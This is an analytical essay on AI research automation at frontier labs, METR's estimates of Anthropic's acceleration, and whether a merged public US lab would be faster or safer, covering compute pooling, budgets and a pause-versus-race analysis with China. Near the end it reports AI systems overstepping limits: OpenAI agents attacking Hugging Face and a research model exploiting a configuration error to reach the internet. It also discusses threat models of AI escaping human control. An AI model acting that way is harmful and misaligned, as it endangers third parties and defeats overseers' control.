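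The 80% is even less certain. Anthropic was hiring quickly, and one employee thought this was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. In informal polls, staff with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, because people had put little effort into them and a person can do tasks much faster without the company improving its models at the same rate. A researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait a week for an experiment to finish.

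In METR's interviews, one researcher described experiments that nobody used to attempt because each took a day or two to program. With Mythos Preview, the researcher said, programming them took almost no time. Another said that colleagues could now "spam 10 ideas" at a system of agents and keep whatever worked. People still choose the ideas and decide which results to believe, so the models are closer to a much better tool for researchers than to a replacement for them.

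If AI models act only as a better tool, research progress should be faster but steady, whereas a strong feedback loop should make it keep accelerating. METR thought a lasting increase in pace had become more plausible than a single jump caused by Mythos Preview, but it found no clear sign of continuous acceleration in the benchmark scores. It said other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, made continuous acceleration more plausible.

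Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR saw no shortage of compute, data or new methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind several times during the project. Without the analysis, outsiders can't estimate *r* or tell how much a shortage of chips for experiments would slow automated research.

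### Closing the loop

Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to mean a future stage when Claude would be able to build and train its own successors. The company says this is neither inevitable nor possible yet. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage it. If he is right, Anthropic asked the public to invest in a company that sells Claude partly so that it can automate Claude's development.

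The prospectus also discusses a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would reach the threshold if it had a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also reach it if AI helped double the pace of progress, provided that automation accounted for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seemed likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

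Anthropic changed its account of this threshold within weeks, which explains why press reports differ. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article that lists a bot as co-author, compared three versions of the filing:

| Filing | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model exceeds it. It had failed to notice an acceleration in time before. |
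| 10 November | It has "made a determination that we have met this threshold". |

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian report that cites Gizmodo, describes the same change between the two November versions. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows this because the doubling counts whether the company has observed it or only expects it. The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. The company didn't think the model had met the threshold, but it wasn't sure. The model also didn't seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

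The determination is weak evidence that the loop has closed. Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. Its incentives were also mixed. Investors can sue a company for failing to mention a risk, which encourages cautious warnings, but research that speeds itself up also makes a company's shares more attractive.

METR's figures are close enough to the threshold of a twofold speed-up in progress that the exact date of crossing it may not mean much. In August 2026 Anthropic said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the researchers involved, at both organisations,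 leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed it.

### Do customers get in the way?

Customers and automated researchers use the same chips to run the same kind of model. If OpenAI's researchers keep doubling their use of coding agents every month, they will soon compete with customers for a large share of those chips. For example, if the researchers started with 1% of the compute that customers use, they would need as much as all the customers combined within seven months.

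More efficient inference eases this conflict a little. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its AI computing power grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of computing power could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. But OpenAI researchers' use grew by more than that in one month.

The scenario *AI 2027* imagines a lab that puts its own research first, so outside users get a shrinking share of its compute. The share of Anthropic's compute used to serve customers also fell between early 2025 and early 2026, so the company has been able to devote a larger share to its own work while keeping its customers.

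Anthropic's research doesn't seem to have fallen behind the *AI 2027* scenario either. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. The comparison is rough, because METR's range is wide and a similar speedup doesn't mean Anthropic's models have the same abilities as the fictional ones. But it's hard to argue that serving customers has held automation far below what a research-first lab was supposed to achieve.

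Part of the reason is that Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code, and its customers want much the same skills from it as Anthropic's researchers do. Alberto (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #114*, puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at more than $2.5 billion in February 2026, when the whole company's was $14 billion. So about 18% of Anthropic's revenue came directly from a product that researchers could use too.

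Work on the product can also improve the model. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and rules the model uses to carry out tasks. Zinner describes a November 2026 experiment in which researchers gave a small model extra attempts at tasks it had failed, using harnesses that corrected for different kinds of mistake. They trained the model on the successful attempts, then tested it with its original harness. Its success rate on a set of tasks involving several apps rose from about 40% to 62%, compared with 53% after ordinary training. A company that builds better harnesses for customers could use this method to get better training data, though it may not work as well for large models.

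Not every product helps in this way, a complaint Google's engineers made about chat and search. A model that is pleasant to chat with isn't necessarily good at running experiments. Coding is also only part of research, and few customers need a model that can tell which of 50 ideas for training language models deserves a big test. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. As coding becomes a smaller obstacle and choosing experiments a larger one, customers may push labs less towards the skills research needs.

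Selling access to models creates a different problem if they become good researchers, because rivals can buy it too. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint thinks these customers are likely to include AI labs that train on Claude's answers. A competitor that obeyed the terms could still use a better coding agent to speed up its own engineering. A lab that wants to increase its lead therefore has a reason to keep its best automated researcher to itself, even if it has enough chips to sell access.

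### Using a model before selling it

A lab can avoid some of this conflict by using its newest model internally while it sells an older one. METR's data included three unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training one in July 2026, one in August to September, and one in September to October. The July model was still unreleased when METR ended its work on 29 October, so Anthropic's staff could have had it for about three months before any customer did. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, so the practice is not new.

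These newer internal models had a large effect on METR's conclusion. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, and METR got 1.9 times by including them. Mowshowitz points out that, from the public models alone, someone could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. Researchers outside the company couldn't have settled this question with the models they could test.

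A lab may use a model only internally because it isn't ready to sell, rather than to save it for research. After training, the lab has to test the model for safety, make it cheap enough to serve and find the chips to run it. Some models may also not be good enough to release. Staff can use a model in the meantime, even if it is too slow or expensive to sell, so for a few months at a time the lab gets some of the benefit of not selling its models.

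A lab can also release a model to only some people. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) describes them as variants of the same underlying model. Only vetted organisations working on cybersecurity and biomedical research could use Mythos. A lab with a model that was especially good at AI research could similarly sell a limited version and let only its own researchers use the full one.

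Commercial labs can't hold back their best models indefinitely. A company that goes many months without a major release, as Google did in 2026, may lose customers even if its researchers have something better. Anthropic would also struggle to meet its compute contracts if it kept its best work private for long.

### What a public lab could do differently

A public lab could reserve its best model for research as long as it liked without losing sales. The extra time would help little if models remained assistants, because commercial labs already get a few months of internal use and their staff lack time to check the results. It would help more if the models could work unsupervised and each new one made the next much easier to build. Competitors would then have to build their own automated researchers, because they couldn't buy the public lab's.

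The lab could also train models for skills that have almost no market, such as predicting which small experiments will still work at large scale. A company can do this too if it expects the research to pay off, and Anthropic's plan to close the loop suggests that Anthropic expects this. But a company with limited chips has to weigh such training against improvements that customers will pay for next month. The public lab, however, would lose feedback from outside programmers.

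If the public lab combined several companies, its researchers could share methods that rivals now hide from one another. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. The merged companies would no longer have this reason to keep secrets from one another, even if the combined lab kept selling products. The lab would also have more people who could check the agents' work.

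A public lab could also measure the feedback properly. It could assign similar research projects at random to teams with older and newer models, give some teams more compute for experiments, and compare the results after six months. This would help separate the effect of AI from that of hiring, and show whether more AI researchers are useful without more chips. A company could run the same trial, but it would be reluctant to withhold its best tools from some of its researchers while competitors used theirs everywhere. A government trying to win a race would be just as reluctant.

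## Would a public lab have more to spend on research?

A public lab that took over the existing companies' projects would have far more compute for research than any one company has now, mostly from pooling their chips and partly from no longer serving their customers. A new government lab alongside the companies could do without customers more easily, but it would start with no chips. Matching OpenAI's research would cost it more than ten times what the Energy Department has requested for AI. Either lab would also have to satisfy agencies, the armed forces and Congress.

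### Three ways to set one up

A government could build a new lab and leave the companies alone. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for public computing modeled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that has run dams and sold electricity since the 1930s. A new lab would have no income of its own unless it sold something. The companies would keep their revenue and compete with the lab for chips and researchers.

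The government could instead merge the companies' projects. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for a takeover in October because he thinks the technology is too dangerous to leave to its current owners. A merged lab would inherit ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and would keep their revenue as long as it kept selling them. It could also limit itself to pre-training and license its models to private companies, which would adapt and sell them. The lab would then earn money without a sales force, though serving customers would still require chips.

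Several governments could also own a lab together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases its plan on Intelsat, which governments set up in the 1960s to run a shared satellite network. Members would invest and receive a return on their shares, so the project would presumably have to sell something. The US would hold 52% of the shares, and countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would together get 10% for free. If the remaining shares all sold at the same price, the US would pay about 58% of the cost.

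The international project would hire companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI to develop the models. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. If compute grows fourfold a year, a threefold increase equals nine and a half months of growth, and a tenfold increase equals 20 months. Other countries would share the cost with the US, but major decisions would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

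### What pooling would add

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Adding Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI brings the total to about 6.1 million, 3.5 times as much. If its compute grew fourfold a year, OpenAI alone would reach that total in about 11 months (log 3.5 ÷ log 4 years). If a lab formed by merging all five had been using half its compute to serve users, dropping all its products would double the compute available for research, equivalent to another six months of growth at that rate.

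So about two thirds of the 17-month gain comes from pooling, and the lab could get that part while still selling ChatGPT and Claude. A lab with less compute than OpenAI would gain more from pooling. Anthropic would gain 14 months.

Berg and Ho got a similar result from their estimate of all the AI chips in the US. They thought consolidation would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, which equals 12 to 14 months of growth at the same rate.

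The 17 months depend on these assumptions:

- The chips can work together without loss. In practice, the labs use several kinds of chip in data centres that are far apart. If a third of the pooled compute went to waste, pooling would be worth about seven months.
- Epoch AI's central estimates are right. If OpenAI's compute is at the top of its range and everyone else's is at the bottom, pooling is worth seven and a half months. In the opposite case it is worth 16.
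- The other labs divide their compute as OpenAI does. If they already give more to research, as Anthropic does, pooling adds more and dropping products adds less, but the total stays at 17 months.
- The merged lab can take over the companies' contracts. Epoch AI counts the compute that each lab uses, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.
- Compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

A merged lab would have trouble sustaining the growth rate. Epoch AI puts the world's working AI compute at about 16 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the merged lab would already have 38% of it. If the lab's compute quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, the lab would have all of the world's AI compute after three years and four months. OpenAI, which started with 11%, could sustain the same growth for more than twice as long. An older Epoch AI report, *Can AI scaling continue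 through 2030?*, assumed that a company could get only 10% to 40% of the available supply for a training run spread over several sites, and the merged lab would start near the top of that range.

### Is it worth dropping the customers?

A merged lab would give up a lot of money for the extra six months. If a government had owned Anthropic in the first half of 2026 and closed Claude to the public, it would have freed at most $3 billion of compute for research. But the government would have had to pay for that compute itself, and it would have lost the $10.7 billion left from sales after serving and marketing costs. That money could have bought more than three times as much compute.

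Dropping customers therefore makes sense only if the lab has more money than it can spend on chips. That could happen, because chips are scarce and governments can borrow. Dropping ChatGPT's users would make more sense than dropping Claude's, because so many of ChatGPT's users pay nothing.

However, closing ChatGPT would be very unpopular, because its users could not switch to Claude or Gemini if the merged lab had closed those too. A new public lab could turn customers away without much fuss, since the companies would still serve them, but unlike the merged lab, it would have no chips. A government would therefore find it hard to get the full 17 months.

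### What it would cost

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, a new lab with no users could match OpenAI's research compute for about $25 billion a year.

A merged lab would cost much more. Multiplying OpenAI's budget by 3.5 gives a combined budget of about $175 billion for the five labs in 2026. This estimate is probably not far off. The same method gives $34 billion for Anthropic, which spent $18.9 billion in the first nine months and seems likely to reach about $30 billion for the year.

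Berg and Ho scale two earlier projects to today's economy, using the share of American GDP that each cost at its peak.

| | Cost per year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department's request for AI, 2027 | $2 billion | 0.006% |
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Merged lab, 2026 | about $175 billion | about 0.6% |
| Apollo programme at its peak | $244 billion | 0.8% |
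| Merged lab, 2027, if spending triples | about $525 billion | about 1.7% |
| Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres, 2026 | nearly $1 trillion | about 3% |

The US has paid for projects on the scale of the merged lab's first year, but the second year would be harder to fund. If the lab's compute spending grew as fast as OpenAI's, which roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, the lab would cost more than twice as much as Apollo did at its peak. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and thinks it might be politically difficult to spend that much on one project. Revenue such as Anthropic's $68 billion a year would help pay for these later costs too.

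These costs also weaken Berg and Ho's estimate that a project on the scale of Apollo would put training compute two years ahead of schedule. In July 2025, they assumed that the government would spend $244 billion a year for three years, that 80% would go to hardware, and that chips would provide 30% more computing per dollar each year. That would pay for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. As a check, they added up the chips that Americans were likely to buy anyway and got the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027.

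If OpenAI quadruples its compute twice more, it will have 28 million chips by then without government help. It wouldn't use them all for one run, because it also needs chips for experiments and customers, but a public lab would need chips for experiments too. Berg and Ho acknowledge that a lab has to test its methods at several smaller scales before a very large run, and that this takes time however much money the lab has. Part of the two-year gain therefore comes from using nearly every chip for a single run, which a sensible lab would be unlikely to do.

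### What the US government pays for now

The Genesis Mission is the closest thing the US has to a national AI project. The White House launched it in November 2025 under the Energy Department and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that its goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade. So it mostly aims to apply AI to science, rather than to build the world's most capable general model.

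According to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. OpenAI planned to spend that total on compute every eight weeks. Darío Gil, who runs the mission, told FedScoop the mission was "limited by funding".

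The Department of Energy's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* puts the department's AI budget at $889 million for 2026 and its request for 2027 at $1.97 billion. Most of the new money would go to an Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, partly for new supercomputers. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) puts the department's entire request, including nuclear weapons, at $53.9 billion. OpenAI planned to spend only slightly less than that on compute in 2026.

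Genesis shows how far a public lab's budget would have to rise before dropping customers made much difference. But it is a poor guide to what Congress would spend in an emergency, since the Manhattan Project also started small and grew enormously once the US was at war.

### Customers inside the government

The case for a faster public lab depends on premise 5, that such a lab would be free of customers' demands and would aim at capability. Genesis already gets many requests for its resources. It received over 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects across all 50 states, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The awards in the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) are for using AI in science, despite the title's mention of super intelligence.

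The department's own offices want AI for many other purposes. Its budget request includes software that finds classified information in documents, predicts how steel behaves in power plants, and helps choose sites for nuclear waste. Nearly a third of the 2026 AI budget went to the agency responsible for nuclear weapons and naval reactors. A more capable public lab would get many more requests like these, and the armed forces would expect priority in a crisis. These users pay no subscription, but running models for them takes chips, just as running models for companies does.

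The public might also want something from the lab. The Townhall opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) calls on the president to direct Genesis toward curing cancer before his term ends. It also proposes that frontier companies spend at least 75% of their compute on serving users.

If a merged lab gave a fifth of its compute to government users and had no other customers, its lead over OpenAI would fall from 17 months to 15. But if Congress applied the 75% rule to the lab, only a quarter of the pooled compute would remain for research, and the lead would fall to five months.

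Some government customers might help research, as customers who are programmers do at Anthropic. An intelligence agency that wants to break codes, for example, needs a model that is good at mathematics. An office that wants shorter memos doesn't need that, and a new lab could send it to the companies. A merged lab would have to serve both customers or make one of them wait.

### Yearly votes

Congress usually sets the Energy Department's budget one year at a time. For 2027, the White House proposed moving $1.2 billion from the department's Office of Science to the new AI office. The House bill gave the AI office nothing and raised the Office of Science's budget by $275 million. A Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis across three offices. By late November 2026, Congress hadn't agreed on a final bill, and the department was operating on 2026 funding until at least 11 December.

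Funding a public lab is difficult partly because AI competes with other research for money. The White House request would have cut the Office of Science by 13%, as FedScoop reported in the spring, and Gil has denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A public lab large enough to affect frontier AI progress would face many more opponents who want the money for other research.

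The federal budget year begins on 1 October, so the temporary funding would last at least ten weeks. If a public lab normally quadrupled its compute every year but could not expand during those ten weeks each year, and never made up the lost time, its compute would grow by a factor of about three a year. In the earlier two-lab model, a company that kept quadrupling its compute would erase the public lab's 3.5-fold head start in a little more than four and a half years.

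Congress can avoid this by approving several years of funding at once. It has also funded AI outside the yearly spending bills. According to the Energy Department's budget request, a tax law gave the department money for cloud computing and for "self-improving AI models". A late vote would affect a lab less if it had sales revenue, but only if Congress let the lab keep that revenue.

### Hiring and building

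Most federal civil servants can't earn more than about $200,000 a year, far less than leading AI researchers make. Congress can grant exceptions, and has long let DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire some experts outside the usual rules. Contractors also run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, so most of their staff aren't civil servants. The University of California ran Los Alamos as a contractor during the Manhattan Project.

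Higher salaries would cost little compared with the chips. Paying 2,000 researchers an extra $1 million each would add $2 billion a year, about 1% of the merged lab's bill. Funding the raises would be easier than persuading Congress to let publicly funded researchers earn several times the president's salary.

Purchasing rules could delay construction. Companies that lose a federal contract can protest, which may hold up the work for up to 100 days. That is nearly as long as SpaceXAI took to build its first Colossus data centre, which it finished in just over four months. Berg and Ho note that 16 months would normally be impressive for a project of that size. A merged lab would avoid some purchasing delays at first, because it would inherit the companies' contracts and building sites.

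Governments also have powers that companies lack. The Defense Production Act lets the US government put its own orders ahead of other customers', and officials used it more than 100 times during the Covid pandemic. Forethought suggests that governments could also waive environmental rules and promise chip makers large purchases years in advance. Power stations of more than three gigawatts have usually taken about five years to build, so a company could gain a lot from such help.

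The Energy Department's contractor-run national laboratories can buy and operate very large computers, which makes them a better starting point for a public lab than an ordinary government office. The House Science Committee notes that the department had the three fastest supercomputers in the world on a November 2025 ranking. The ranking leaves out most of the AI companies' clusters, so it doesn't show that the department could match them.

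### One lab, fewer bets

A single lab may also try fewer ideas. Suppose five companies each try a different approach, and each approach has a 20% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. A merged lab that used all its chips on one of these approaches would have a 20% chance. It could raise that to 67% by funding all five, but each would then have only a fifth of the chips, and the lab would lose much of the benefit of pooling them for large training runs.

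The current labs are less varied than this example suggests. Tworek complained that they were all refining the same technology, and five companies running nearly the same experiments waste a lot of compute. A merged lab could run each experiment once and use the remaining chips for ideas nobody is testing.

But the same few leaders would choose those ideas. If a government had merged OpenAI and DeepMind in 2018 and put DeepMind's leaders in charge, they might well have given OpenAI's work on language models a small budget. As a separate lab, OpenAI didn't need their approval.

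The Manhattan Project shows that one organisation can pursue several approaches at once. It worked on both uranium and plutonium bombs, and built plants that enriched uranium in different ways, because nobody knew which would work in time. A public AI lab could give separate teams their own chips and let them pursue different ideas. It would need leaders willing to keep funding approaches they thought were wrong, and a Congress that didn't treat the failures as waste.

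A merged lab might also be run no better than the average company. A lab's speed depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to promote, when to restart a failed training run and which old code to replace. When several companies compete, the best-run one can pull ahead and the others can copy it. If the best-run company gets twice as much research out of each chip as the average one, pooling would put a merged lab with average management only five months ahead, compared with 11 months for one run as well as the best company.

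Forethought considered the same trade-off in 2024 and couldn't tell whether the gain from pooling chips would outweigh the extra bureaucracy and the loss of innovation. With 3.5 times OpenAI's compute, a merged lab would start out ahead unless it got less than 28% as much research out of each chip as OpenAI does. That would take extraordinarily bad management, but a smaller loss of efficiency could put it behind within a few years if its budget also grew more slowly than a company's.

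## Would faster progress weaken the safety case for a single public lab?

Faster progress wouldn't necessarily weaken the safety case, but it would make the case depend on the lab pausing. A lab that reaches dangerous systems nine months early has to pause for nine months just to make up for arriving early. It can do that safely only if it is far enough ahead of China, and a project founded to beat China would find it hard to pause. Merging the American labs would create room to pause even if the merged lab were no faster than the separate labs are now.

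### The case for one project

People who want a single lab for safety reasons hope it would face fewer rivals, guard its models better and be free to stop. Davidson and Hadshar examined these hopes in their 2024 Forethought analysis of a single Western project and found problems with most of them.

Competing labs have a reason to hurry and skimp on safety. Merging them would remove some of that pressure, but teams inside one lab can race each other too. A government could also regulate the companies instead of merging them. Competition can also help safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and may try to sell safer models if customers can tell the difference.

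A single lab would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would help defend them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so it might attract more serious attacks, and sooner. Davidson and Hadshar think it would probably protect its model weights from ordinary criminals and small states. They are less confident that it would protect them from China, which would have a stronger motive to steal the weights.

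A reader who commented on their essay gave another argument for fewer projects, comparing each new AI system to a ball drawn from an urn that contains some disastrous ones. Suppose each of five projects has a 10% chance of building an AI that escapes human control and causes a catastrophe. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one project does so is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, compared with 10% for a single project.

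Davidson replied that one good project could save the rest by finding and sharing a way to make AI reliably safe. If each project independently had a 40% chance of finding such a method, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five would find it. Real projects use similar methods and would often succeed or fail together, so both gaps would be smaller than these figures suggest. Davidson expected his argument to hold for the next few years. He thought it could easily fail once AI could design weapons that could end the world, and a faster lab would bring that point closer.

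### Moving time from before to after

The obvious objection to a faster lab is that everyone else would have less time to prepare. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He notes that in only four years, AI models went from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

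Davidson and Hadshar reply that speeding up American development could reduce racing, because a lab with a longer lead has more room to slow down when its systems become dangerous. They add that this works best if the leader knows how far ahead it is.

Some invented dates illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose the leading American lab would build dangerous systems in 24 months and China would follow seven months later, the average lag Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models. Suppose also that a merged lab with no customers would build them nine months sooner than the leading lab, roughly the time its compute advantage would save if better methods account for half of all progress.

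| | Dangerous systems arrive | Longest pause before a rival catches up | Nearest rival arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American companies, one month apart | Month 24 | 1 month | Month 25 |
| One lab, no faster than the companies | Month 24 | 7 months | Month 31 |
| One lab, nine months faster | Month 15 | 16 months | Month 31 |
| The faster lab, if China speeds up by five months | Month 15 | 11 months | Month 26 |
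| The faster lab, if China speeds up by nine months | Month 15 | 7 months | Month 22 |
| The faster lab, if China steals the finished model | Month 15 | None | Month 15 |

The nearest rival builds dangerous systems in month 31 whether or not the merged lab is faster. A faster merged lab would build them nine months earlier, which only shifts nine months from before the systems exist to after. Even without any increase in speed, merging the companies adds six months to the possible pause, because the nearest competitor is then in China instead of across town. The one-month gap between companies is realistic, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon kept first place for less than a month.

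In general, if the original lead is *L* months, the lab gains *X* months and China gains *Y* months, the longest possible pause is *L* + *X* − *Y* months. The lab has to pause for *X* months to restore the original date, which is possible only if *Y* is no greater than *L*. In this example, if China speeds up by more than seven months, the project leaves the world with less time than the companies would have, however carefully the lab behaves.

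A month during a pause may be more useful than a month beforehand. Forethought thinks safety work is especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when researchers can study the system that worries them. Lawmakers might also act faster once they can see such a system. But people outside the lab, such as hospital planners or vaccine makers, lose the nine earlier months and may learn nothing from the pause unless the lab tells them what it has built.

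The pause could also be shorter than the table suggests. METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, partly through AI research automation. If a Chinese lab sped up by the same amount, it could close a 16-month gap in eight months. A lab also keeps receiving chips during a pause. If its compute quadrupled every year, it would have 2.8 times as much after nine months, so its progress might be much faster when it resumed training.

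A government could lengthen the lead by slowing China down instead. If tighter controls on chip exports delayed China by five months, a merged lab's nearest rival would arrive in month 36, and dangerous systems would arrive no sooner. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, calls for the US to extend its lead over China, partly to gain time for managing risks. Export controls could also push China to build its own chips faster, but they don't start by reducing the time the US has to prepare.

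### How rivals might react

The calculation depends heavily on how China would respond to a merger. Davidson and Hadshar think China would probably speed up its own development and try harder to steal weights. It might also merge its own projects, or slow the US down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a long American lead would be dangerous in itself. They start from two beliefs common among people who favour a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this. A rival government would then see an American project as a threat to its survival. Unless it could keep up by stealing the research, it would have a reason to attack while it still had time.

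Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the US would have no reason to race. The US might hide its progress, but that would be hard with a project this large. Or the rival might expect to win, which requires a close race with no time to spare for safety. If they are right, the US can take the 16-month pause in the table only while China tolerates being 16 months behind.

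Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warn that China "would not sit idle" while an American project tried to monopolise advanced AI. China could start by spying and covertly hacking training runs to spoil them, then openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and finally use missiles. Satellites could easily find a huge data centre in the desert. Burying it would take three to five times as long as building it above ground and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

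Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will deter both sides from trying for a monopoly, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation served as a deterrent in the Cold War. By slowing the arrival of superintelligence, sabotage or the threat of it could give the world more time to prepare, but it could also start a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war, and cites several writers who doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

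All of this is theory, apart from a war game cited by Katzke and Futerman in which countries that were falling behind regularly attacked. Leaders in Beijing may not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to bomb anything, and might instead spend more on chips, which would still shorten the pause.

Katzke and Futerman argue that both countries would do better by holding back. In their example, each country gets 10 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets none. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* expects 10*p* points from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is greater than 1/9.

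The points are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, the country would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. An American project whose stated aim was to win would make it hard for China to have either level of confidence.

### Would the lab stop?

A lab with a long lead might not use it to pause. Davidson and Hadshar point out that politicians who create a lab to beat China may find it harder to slow down at the crucial moment, because they would have to explain to voters why the lab had stopped when it was winning.

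Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of their AI rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set a limit of three in a million on the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead. Fear of a German bomb had been the main reason for starting the Manhattan Project, but Germany had surrendered before the test. The project continued without its original rival, though the US was still at war with Japan, so the case doesn't clearly show what happens when a race ends.

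A longer lead does make pausing more reasonable, even for a government that cares only about its own survival. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US doesn't. On those odds, such a government would build it. Suppose a six-month pause would halve the chance of losing control, to 5%. Roughly speaking, the pause is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of China finishing first by more than five percentage points. The pause probably wouldn't raise it that much if the US had a 16-month lead, but almost certainly would if the lead were only one month.

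The companies' own pauses in 2026 were much shorter than that. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. That pause lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, and training restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

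The two general halts lasted less than four weeks in total. OpenAI used them to repair its security and then carried on, so they are weak evidence that a company would give up months of progress because a model was too capable. Google's decision to shelve Gemini 3.5 Pro seems unrelated to danger.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had "incurred great cost" in strengthening its security. But it kept working on its products, so it could still earn money from existing models while training was paused. A merged lab with no products would cost about $175 billion a year, or nearly $15 billion for each month of a pause. The lab could use the time and chips for safety research, but Congress might still ask what it was getting for the money.

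Anthropic wants the industry to slow down together. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow its own development unless other labs slow theirs. That condition is understandable, since its nearest rival may be a month behind. The best safety argument for a merger is that a single lab could decide to slow down without needing an agreement among five competitors.

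A government might be able to stop all the companies without buying them. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5, then the leading model, over cybersecurity worries. If it could stop training at every company just as firmly, it would get the seven-month pause in the second row of the table without creating a faster lab. But withdrawing a public model is easier than checking what a company trains in private. The same administration would also be in charge of a public lab, and Leicht thinks it acted hastily in June and barely considered the effect on its allies.

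Fist and colleagues would rather prepare a slower response in advance. The government would define how much research automation is dangerous, and would give companies that passed that point incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm.

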